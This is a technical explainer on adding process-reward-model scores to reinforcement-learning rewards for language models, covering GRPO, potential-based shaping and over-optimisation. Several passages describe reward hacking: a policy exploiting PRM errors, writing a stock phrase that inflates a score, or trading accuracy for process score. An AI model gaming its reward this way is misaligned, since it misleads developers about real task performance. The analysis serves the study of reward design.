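# Adding process scores to a reward: shaping, centring within groups, and over-optimisation

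## What is a process score, and why add it to the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its outputs. A checker gives each output a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers use this method to improve large language models at tasks that take many steps, such as mathematics and programming. The simplest reward for these tasks, called the base reward or outcome reward, depends only on the result. It is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

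A process score is an additional number that rates the intermediate steps of a solution. It usually comes from a second, learned model called a process reward model (PRM). Developers add it because a single score at the end of a long solution gives little information about which steps helped and which hurt.

### How a reward changes a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The policy π is the rule that assigns these probabilities, and it depends on the model's adjustable parameters θ. For a prompt q, π(o | q) is the probability that the policy writes exactly the answer o. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected reward J(θ), which is the average of the reward R(o) over all the answers the policy might write, weighted by their probabilities.

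To do this the algorithm needs the gradient of J, meaning the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected reward fastest. The reward has no gradient of its own, since a check that marks an answer right or wrong does not depend on θ. The probabilities do. The expected reward is the sum of π(o | q) × R(o) over all answers, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Putting the second fact into the first gives the policy-gradient formula:

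∇J(θ) = E[ R(o) × ∇ log π(o | q) ]

E stands for the average over answers drawn from the policy, so a developer can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging. ∇ log π(o | q) is the direction that makes answer o more likely, and the reward sets how much weight that direction gets. Ronald Williams published the first algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, in 1992.

If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the formula makes correct answers more likely, but wrong answers contribute nothing to the update. Most algorithms therefore replace the raw reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus a reference level, such as the policy's average reward on that prompt. An answer becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reference level does not depend on the sampled answer, subtracting it does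 not change the average update and can make individual updates much less noisy.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Where should the reference level come from? Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict it, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

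Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two out of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The algorithm also uses clipping, borrowed from PPO, to limit how much credit it gives for moving a token's probability away from its value at sampling time.

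The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than its predecessors, because the advantage comes only from the comparison within the group. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers for each question.

The original GRPO objective also includes a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and the objective subtracts β times the divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 and estimated the divergence for each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the two probabilities are equal, x is 1 and the estimate is zero. If the policy gives the token twice the probability that the reference model does, x is 0.5 and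 the estimate is about 0.19.

Several later recipes omit the penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Both take their reward from a rule that checks the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still presents the penalty as part of the standard objective. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is usually meant to limit over-optimisation of a learned reward model, so the case for keeping it is stronger when the reward includes a learned process score.

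### What a reward at the end leaves out

If the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO can't distinguish the good steps in a solution from the bad ones. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a five-step solution with a logical error in the third step. Training on the outcome may penalise the whole sequence, including the two sound steps before the error. Such mistakes in credit tend to cancel out, because sound steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. But this takes a great many samples, and in a longer solution more tokens share the same reward.

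The base reward also gives full credit to faulty solutions that reach the right answer, and this mistake does not cancel. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained on final answers alone. The question was how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found six masks a day, then doubled the figure because "there are 2 days in a day", and reached the correct answer, 12.

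A prompt also contributes nothing to the update when all the answers in its group are right, or all are wrong, because every score then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a "silent group" and adds that silence shows only that the sampled answers all got the same score, not that the prompt is unimportant. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent answers is silent with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. If the policy solves a problem one time in fifty, a group of 16 has about a 72% chance of containing no correct answer, and a group of 64 still has about a 27% chance.

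Silent groups, whose rewards have no variance, are common enough to matter. When *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trained a model to assess image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) were silent.

*DAPO* (2025), a modified form of GRPO, deals with silent groups without changing the reward. It discards them and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. Papers disagree about how much this slows training. *DAPO* reports that the extra sampling need not slow it, because a few very long answers already take up most of the generation time, and that the filtered run reached the same performance sooner. In *MR-IQA-2*, the same filter improved the results but required 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more time per epoch, so *MR-IQA-2* went back to plain GRPO. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of answers needed to see at least one success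 and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. That is about 10 answers for a success rate of 10% and about 100 for a success rate of 1%. The filter therefore needs the most samples on the hardest problems, and it discards every sample on a problem that the policy never solves.

A process score changes the reward instead. Two wrong answers can differ in how far they got before going wrong, and scoring their steps can give them different rewards. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the two approaches as complementary because a richer reward makes unanimous groups rarer and filtering makes the remaining ones harmless.

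### What a process score estimates

Some PRMs estimate how likely the final answer is to be correct, given the solution so far. Others estimate whether the step itself is correct. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call these "value" and "correctness", and note that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a correct answer.

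A step can be correct without improving the chance of solving the problem. For example, a student who begins a geometry problem by restating the given lengths has made a correct step but no progress. An arithmetic slip that later work is sure to expose makes a step incorrect but does little harm to the outcome. A score for correctness would rate the restatement higher, while a score for the chance of success might well rate the step with the slip higher. The chance of success also depends on who finishes the solution, since a strong model recovers from errors that would cause a weak one to fail.

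Names in the literature do not always match this distinction. Uesato and colleagues trained one model to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be correct. They called it an outcome-supervised reward model because its labels came from outcomes, but it scores each step, so a developer could add its scores to a base reward like any other process score.

### Where the scores come from

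The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. All steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, this yielded 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Human labels are expensive and can be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, though the only support it cites is a discussion on the dataset's public issue page.

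Automatic labels avoid most of the expense. Math-Shepherd, as *LeanPRM* (2026) summarises it, estimates the quality of a step from the correctness of sampled continuations. In outline, a developer stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times and counts the correct answers. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step's estimated value is 0.75. OmegaPRM searches for errors more efficiently by arranging partial solutions in a tree and using binary search to find the first mistake. Labels from continuations measure the chance of success, and *CodeTool* (2025) criticises them for neglecting whether the step itself is correct.

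Programs that check logical arguments mechanically can provide correctness labels without human annotators. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes work that labels steps with two such programs, Z3 and Isabelle. *LeanPRM* uses labels from a third, Lean, to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language.

A PRM is usually trained as a classifier on labelled steps. It outputs a score r between 0 and 1 for each step, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the step was good and about 2.3 if it was bad, so the loss penalises confident errors heavily. Generative PRMs write a critique before judging the step, and many then use the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no" as the score.

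A developer can also skip the training and use an existing language model as the judge, often with a rubric, a list of criteria for it to apply. Rubrics suit open-ended tasks that have no answer key, and they let people inspect the standard of judgement. However, Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading score even when the written critique reads well. Models that write critiques also tend to be slower, which matters when training requires a score for every step of every sampled answer.

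### Two early studies

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process feedback on a natural-language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contained at least one wrong step.

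They trained the policy by expert iteration rather than by policy gradient. In expert iteration, the policy generates many candidates, a selection rule keeps the best, and the policy learns to imitate them. For training with the PRM, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step and the PRM picked the highest-scoring one, repeating until the policy reached an answer.

Training on final answers alone gave a final-answer error of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% from imitating human worked solutions, but its trace error was higher, at 19.8% compared with 11.4%. This supports process feedback in a broad sense, though the feedback was imitation of people, not a process score. A more direct comparison for PRMs used expert iteration, starting from the model that had imitated human solutions. Expert iteration with the outcome-supervised reward model ended at 12.7% final-answer error and 3.4% trace error,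 and with the PRM it ended at 12.9% and 3.8%. Human step labels brought no visible gain over outcome labels, and differences this small are well within the disagreement among the raters.

This is probably because the outcome-supervised model had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the final answer, but caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps more often lead to good results.

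Lightman and colleagues instead tested which reward model is better at picking out a correct solution. They generated many solutions to each problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, and selected the one each reward model ranked highest. The process-supervised model chose correct solutions more often than the outcome-supervised one, and its lead widened as the number of candidates grew. Its choices were correct for 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. In this comparison, the scores were used only to choose among finished answers, not to train the policy. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) introduced the work as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which can easily be mistaken for a description of how the policy was trained.

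That limits what the result implies for training. A PRM may rank a fixed policy's solutions well and still have errors that a policy learns to exploit during training. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this behaviour, known as reward hacking, as a reason not to rely on PRMs as the main reward.

### The combined reward

Step scores can enter training in more than one way. DeepSeek tried a version of GRPO that used them in place of a single score for the whole answer. It normalised all the step scores in a group together and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. The alternative is to keep the checked answer as the base reward and add the process score to it:

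**total reward = base reward + λ × process score**

Here the developer chooses the process weight λ, and setting it to zero means training on outcomes alone. The process score may be one number for the whole answer, such as the average over its steps, or a separate number given at each step. Two wrong answers with average step scores of 0.9 and 0.3 both have a base reward of 0, but with λ = 0.2 their total rewards are 0.18 and 0.06, so training now favours the first answer over the second in a group that would otherwise have given no training signal.

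## When does an added reward leave the best policy unchanged?

An added reward can give the wrong behaviour the highest return. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the extra reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

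Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose a developer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives −1 + 3 = 2, while a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. If the number of moves has no limit, the agent can always increase its total reward by repeating this loop, so it never has a reason to finish.

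The developer can fix this by subtracting the 3 when the agent moves back. The loop then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as before the developer added anything.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule for reward shaping, the practice of adding an auxiliary reward to make learning easier. They work with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward. The probability of each new state depends only on s and the action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards.

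A potential function Φ gives every state a number. In the row of positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The shaping bonus for a move is the discounted change in potential:

**F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. Φ can be any function of the state, including a bad one. According to the online notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus published a similar result in 1975.

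To see why it works, add up the bonuses over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, discounting each one:

- The first step gives γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- The second gives γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- The third gives γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and for n steps it gives:

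**shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)**

The agent has not yet acted in s₀, so no policy can change Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of at most 10 in absolute value, that term is below 0.0003 in absolute value after 100 steps. The bonus therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

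The same holds for single actions. Klassen shows that the bonus lowers the expected return from taking any action in state s by Φ(s), whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, so the best action in each state does not change.

### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which later authors sometimes overstate. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as Ng and colleagues point out, but *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a potential-based bonus as the only difference two reward functions can have if they share an optimal policy.

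They claim only that any other change to the reward *may* make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task. For every bonus that lacks the potential-based form, there is some choice of transition probabilities and base reward for which the bonus makes a worse policy optimal. The notes *Inverse RL* explicitly state the assumption that the transition probabilities can be picked arbitrarily. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) later strengthened the result, and according to *Reward Shaping* the newer version assumes less about the transitions.

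In a particular task, many other bonuses are harmless. For example, if every episode lasts exactly ten steps, an undiscounted bonus of 1 per step adds 10 to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same. If the agent can choose how long to continue, the same bonus rewards it for delay. The converse is a reason for caution when a developer does not know the task's structure, but it does not show that a given process score will do damage.

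### Tasks that end

A solution to a mathematics problem is finite, and usually short and undiscounted, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not fade. The term also depends on the agent's actions, because different actions lead to different final states. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the original proof covered only tasks that run forever or have a single absorbing state (an end state that the agent can never leave).

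*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two end states. The first earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent chooses between them from a state with potential 0. Without shaping, it should choose the second. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

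Grześ had earlier proposed giving no bonus on the last move, but this doesn't solve the problem because the same differences in potential can occur one step before the end. The solution is to set the potential of the final state to zero and still give the bonus for the last move. Suppose the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9 and the episode then ends. The bonuses are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2, the negative of the starting potential. The last bonus cancels the earlier gains, so the total is the same whatever route the agent took.

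Without discounting, the potential at the end states can be any constant, not just zero, if all end states share it. With discounting, zero is safer, because any other constant is multiplied by γⁿ, which depends on how long the episode lasts. The condition also applies to episodes that stop early. If a developer cuts off answers at a maximum length, the cut-off text is a final state and needs a potential of zero, even though the same text would keep its ordinary potential if the answer continued.

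### A bonus as a first guess

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) explains how the bonus can help Q-learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and updates the table after each move.

Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives the shaping bonus, and the other receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value for state s. He proved that the two make identical corrections to their Q-values if they have the same experiences. For example, a move in Klassen's row might go from potential 3 to potential 6 with a reward of −1. If γ = 1 and the first learner's Q-values are all still zero, it receives −1 + 3 = 2 against an estimate of 0, so its error is 2. The second learner receives −1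 and moves from a state with an estimated value of 3 to one with an estimated value of 6, so its error is −1 + 6 − 3 = 2.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' values, so the two learners behave alike.

A potential function is therefore an initial estimate of how good each state is. The ideal estimate is the state's true value under the best policy, because the learner then has nothing left to learn about future rewards. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where each attempted move earns a reward of −1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential, which is roughly the total reward the agent will receive on its way to the goal.

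The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but a bad guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that a learner whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to find a goal.

### The process reward model as a potential function

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action appends the next token or step to it. The base reward comes at the end, and γ is normally 1, so the value of a state is the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer from that point.

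Some PRMs estimate exactly this, including the one in *FunPRM* (2026), which scores partial programs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains a reward model to predict the finished response's score at each token. Ordinary reward models, trained only on the last token, make poor potential functions because their accuracy at picking the better of two responses was often close to chance when they were given only half of each. Nikulkov's training raised that accuracy to 88.9% for the largest model tested.

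Other PRMs estimate whether a step is correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) criticises them for giving no effective guidance about later steps. Such a score can still serve as Φ, because the theorem allows any function of the state, but the score is a worse estimate of the state's value.

The potential-based shaping theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same if the added reward is the change in a PRM's score and the final potential is zero. It does not cover adding the scores themselves, so using a PRM is not enough to secure the guarantee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that it is, calling PRMs a "principled approach" on the basis of this theorem.

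The final-state condition is decisive in text generation. A text can only grow, so there is only one route to each state, and *any* set of step scores can be written as changes in a potential Φ, where Φ is the total of the scores so far. If three steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the potentials are 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.1, and their differences are the original scores. The potential-based form alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy is unchanged. That depends on whether the last bonus subtracts the accumulated total, here 2.1.

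In text generation without discounting, the best policy is therefore guaranteed to stay the same if the bonuses add up to the same total for every complete answer to a given prompt. Taking differences between neighbouring scores, as in the Delta method, is not enough by itself to ensure this.

The guide's example fails the test as it stands. It sets Φ to the fraction of reasoning steps that are logically valid. A correct answer with four valid steps out of five ends with Φ = 0.8, and one with five out of five ends with Φ = 1, so the second gets 0.2 more reward unless the developer resets Φ to zero at the end of both.

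*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) has the same difficulty. It uses a learned score for reasoning quality as Φ, sets the score of the bare question to zero and adds up the bonuses. Its own derivation shows that the total equals the score of the finished response. The paper presents the method as preserving the optimal policy, but the total differs from answer to answer, so the bonus still favours responses with high scores. Correct answers may still earn more reward than wrong ones if the bonus is small enough, but that would need a separate argument.

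*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) sets Φ to the logarithm of the estimated chance of success. If the final potential is kept and λ = 1, two correct answers that the model rates at 0.9 and 0.3 differ by about 1.1 in total reward, which is more than the reward difference between a right and a wrong answer.

### Why the bonus amounts to a baseline

Suppose a developer does meet the final-state condition. What the bonus then does to training depends on how the algorithm adds up the rewards.

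Many policy-gradient methods weight each step by the rewards from that step onward, because a step cannot affect rewards that came before it. Write sₜ for the text before step t and R for the base reward at the end. Without shaping, the weight on every step is R. With shaping, the later bonuses telescope:

weight on step t = R + Φ(final state) − Φ(sₜ) = R − Φ(sₜ)

The final potential is zero, so the bonus only subtracts Φ(sₜ). This is a baseline, a reference level of the kind used to compute an advantage. It depends on the text before the step but not on the step the policy chooses next. For a given text sₜ, the baseline's average contribution to the update is Φ(sₜ) times the average of ∇ log π over the possible next steps. The average of ∇ log π equals the gradient of the sum of those steps' probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. The baseline therefore leaves the average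 update unchanged.

A baseline can still make individual updates more informative. Suppose the PRM puts the chance of success at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 before the four steps of a solution, and the final answer is wrong. The third step was the mistake, since the chance fell from 0.6 to 0.1 after it. Without a baseline, all four steps have a weight of 0. Subtracting the PRM's estimates as a baseline changes the weights to −0.5, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.1. The last step gets only a small penalty because success was already unlikely before it. But the second step, which was sound, gets the same penalty as the mistake, and distinguishing the two requires further samples.

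An algorithm could distinguish the second and third steps immediately by giving each step only its own change in score, which is 0 for the second and −0.5 for the third. But it would then no longer add up the later bonuses, so it would lose the cancellation that keeps the best policy unchanged. The average update is still correct if the PRM's estimates are exactly right for the current policy, but if they are wrong, the algorithm rewards steps for raising a mistaken score.

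PPO already subtracts a baseline of this kind, its value network's prediction of the reward to come. If that prediction is exact, shaping has no effect, because the bonus lowers both the reward to come and the prediction by Φ(sₜ), leaving the advantage the same. A good potential function can help while the network is still inaccurate, much as a good first guess helps in Q-learning. A developer can also use the learned score directly as the prediction. When Nikulkov used one model as both reward model and value network, peak memory use fell by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with no loss in the quality of the trained language model.

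Such estimates go out of date because training changes the policy that finishes the answer. An outdated Φ still leaves the best policy unchanged, but it makes a poorer baseline. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which shaping with a value function from another policy did harm. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover the speed of learning or estimated values added directly as rewards.

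### Why it cancels within a group

GRPO in its usual form compares whole answers. With a potential-based bonus and a final potential of zero, the total for answer i is:

total reward = Rᵢ − Φ(q)

All the answers in a group start from the same prompt q, so the bonus shifts every total by the same amount. The group mean shifts with them and the standard deviation stays the same. In the earlier group of eight answers, two of them correct, setting Φ(q) to 0.25 gives totals of 0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones, with a mean of 0. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as before, so scoring every step has had no effect. This cancellation depends on comparing whole-answer totals. Centring the bonuses step by step can prevent it when answers have different numbers of steps.

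Shaping also adds no training signal to a group that had none. If all eight answers are wrong, each total is −Φ(q) and every advantage is zero, even if some answers got closer to a solution than others.

Adding up the bonuses from each step onward avoids the cancellation but doesn't help much with problems that the policy never solves. The weights are then −Φ(sₜ), so individual updates are no longer zero. But these weights act as a baseline, which contributes nothing to the average update. If the policy has no chance of success, the base reward contributes nothing on average either, so the nonzero updates are noise. Q-learning differs because its initial values influence which actions the agent tries.

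### Safety from gaming and the lack of a new preference

The same cancellation protects the policy from errors in the PRM. Suppose a stock phrase such as "we verify this carefully" raises the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9 without improving the solution. A policy that writes the phrase receives +0.5 at that point and −0.9 at the end, for a total of −0.4. A policy that omits it receives 0 and then −0.4, which is the same total. The added reward therefore gives no incentive to write the phrase, however badly the PRM overrates it. This remains true with a KL penalty, because adding the same constant to every policy's reward does not change the trade-off between reward and penalty.

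But by the same arithmetic, the bonus cannot favour good reasoning over bad when the result is the same. A sound solution to the face-mask problem and the one that reached 12 by a meaningless doubling both have a base reward of 1 and bonuses that sum to −Φ(q). To make training favour the sound solution, a developer has to let the totals differ, for example by adding λ times the average step score. The potential-based guarantee then no longer applies, and the policy can gain from anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the reasoning.

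A small λ reduces the effect of the process score but does not guarantee that policies keep their original ranking. If the process score lies between 0 and 1 and λ is below 1, every correct answer still earns more than every wrong one, but among policies that are only sometimes right, one that solves fewer problems can earn more on average. Suppose one policy solves 50% of the problems with an average process score of 0.3, and another solves 45% with an average score of 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the first earns an average of 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 and the second 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.63, so the combined reward favours the second.

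## What does a policy learn from a process score added to its reward?

Training shifts the policy towards answers with a higher total reward. The size of the shift depends on the process weight λ and on β, the strength of the KL penalty. It also depends on how the developer combines the step scores into one number, because some rules reward extra steps and others reward leaving steps out.

### The weight and the KL penalty

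Let S(o) be the process score of a whole answer o. Training with a KL penalty maximises the average of R(o) + λS(o), minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model. The policy that does this best is:

**best π(o | q) ∝ reference π(o | q) × exp((R(o) + λS(o)) / β)**

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The best policy gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's total reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

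*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so a little extra probability must have the same value on every answer. That value for answer o is R(o) + λS(o) − β(log(π(o)/reference π(o)) + 1). Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(o) gives the formula. Physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered what control theorists had derived in the 2000s.

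If two correct answers have process scores that differ by 0.2, then with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.05 their exponents differ by 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 2. The odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other therefore rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the lower-scoring answer was ten times as likely under the reference model, it is only about 1.4 times as likely under the best policy. With DeepSeek's β of 0.04, the odds would rise by a factor of about 12.

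The process score changes the odds between equally correct answers only through the ratio λ/β, so halving both λ and β leaves those odds unchanged. Without a KL penalty, even a tiny positive λ makes the highest-scoring correct answer the best one.

With λ = 0, by contrast, the best policy keeps equally correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Training may not reach that policy in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the network can't represent the ideal policy exactly, a small β drives it to concentrate on a few valid outputs. So a policy trained on outcomes alone can also lose variety, but adding the process score makes it systematically favour some correct answers over others.

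The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it could find every answer, which can be misleading on hard problems. Suppose the reference model solves a problem one time in a million. With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one with the same process score by e²⁰, about 485 million, so the best policy is almost always right. But a run that samples 16 answers has only about a 0.002% chance of seeing a correct one, so its updates favour the wrong answers with the best process scores.

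### Why a small weight does not protect correctness

Even when the weight λ is small enough that every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, the reward can still favour a less accurate policy, as the comparison at λ = 0.2 showed. With λ = 0.3, a policy that is right 50% of the time with a mean score of 0.9 gets an average reward of 0.50 + 0.27 = 0.77. A policy that is right 60% of the time with a mean score of 0.5 gets 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, so the reward favours the policy that is 10 percentage points less accurate.

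Losing some accuracy increases the total reward whenever the weight λ times the gain in mean score is larger than the loss. Here the gain of 0.4 in mean score adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the reward, and the loss of accuracy subtracts 0.10. To prevent the policy from ever gaining reward by losing more than one percentage point of accuracy, λ would have to be 0.01 or less.

Adding a process score can lower a policy's success rate even when every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, because the policy learns general ways of working, each with some chance of success. A habit of checking every line may raise the PRM's score on every problem but make the policy run out of space on the long ones. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports something like this in a video-editing agent. A fixed process weight led to rising process reward and falling outcome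 reward after update 30, possibly because the agent spent its limited interactions on inspection and reflection.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the answer term "should usually dominate" and warns that too much weight on process quality may reward plausible but false steps. By contrast, *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) argues that the accuracy term in a weighted sum can dominate so heavily that a model does best by guessing the answer and omitting the reasoning.

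Both complaints are fair, but addressing one requires a smaller λ and addressing the other requires a larger one. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, a difference of 0.2 in process score changes the odds between two correct answers by only about 4%. A weight small enough to prevent the policy from ever trading accuracy for process score is therefore too small to teach it much about the reasoning.

### How GRPO can cancel a small weight

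So far we have treated λ as a fixed multiplier, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and have process scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With λ = 0.3, their total rewards are 0.27, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.03, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With λ = 0.003, the rewards are a hundred times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same. When the base rewards in a group are all equal, any positive λ therefore gives the same advantages, and only setting λ to zero removes the effect of the process score.

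*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this effect in agents that act over about 50 steps. The shaping bonus had a tiny effect on an episode's total reward, at most λ, but it dominated the updates because of how the training code standardised rewards. The code treated each step as a separate sample and standardised up to 200 of them together. Dividing by the small spread of the step rewards produced advantages of 5 to 9 in absolute value.

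Mostly correct groups have a related problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which concerns penalties for long answers, the analysis shows that some correct answers in such a group must receive a negative advantage however small the penalty is. *SmartThinker* (2026) derives an upper limit on the weight of a length reward that avoids this. The same algebra works for a process score. If a fraction p of the group is right, a right answer with score Sᵢ keeps a non-negative advantage only if:

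λ × (mean score of the group − Sᵢ) ≤ 1 − p

Suppose seven of eight answers are right, the mean process score is 0.8 and one right answer scores 0.4. Then λ can be at most 0.125/0.4, or about 0.31, without penalising that answer. With the same process scores, the limit falls to about 0.04 if 63 of 64 answers are right, and to zero if all are right. A weight that was safe early in training can start to penalise correct answers because the policy has improved.

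*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of GRPO with a primary and an auxiliary reward. In the model, the largest safe auxiliary weight differs between prompts and is zero for some, so no positive weight is safe for a mixed set of prompts. In the paper's experiments, the choice of weights affected how soon the auxiliary reward came to dominate, but not the final result of training.

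### Adding or multiplying

A developer can also make the process score count only for correct answers, for example by using R × (1 + λS) as the reward. A wrong answer gets 0 however good its steps look, and a right answer gets between 1 and 1 + λ.

In the earlier example, if each policy's mean score is the same on its right answers as on all its answers, the less accurate policy now earns 0.5 × 1.27 = 0.635 and the more accurate one earns 0.6 × 1.15 = 0.69, which restores the correct order. The protection is only partial, because a policy that is right 56% of the time with a mean score of 0.9 earns 0.71, still more than the 0.69 earned by the policy that is right 60% of the time.

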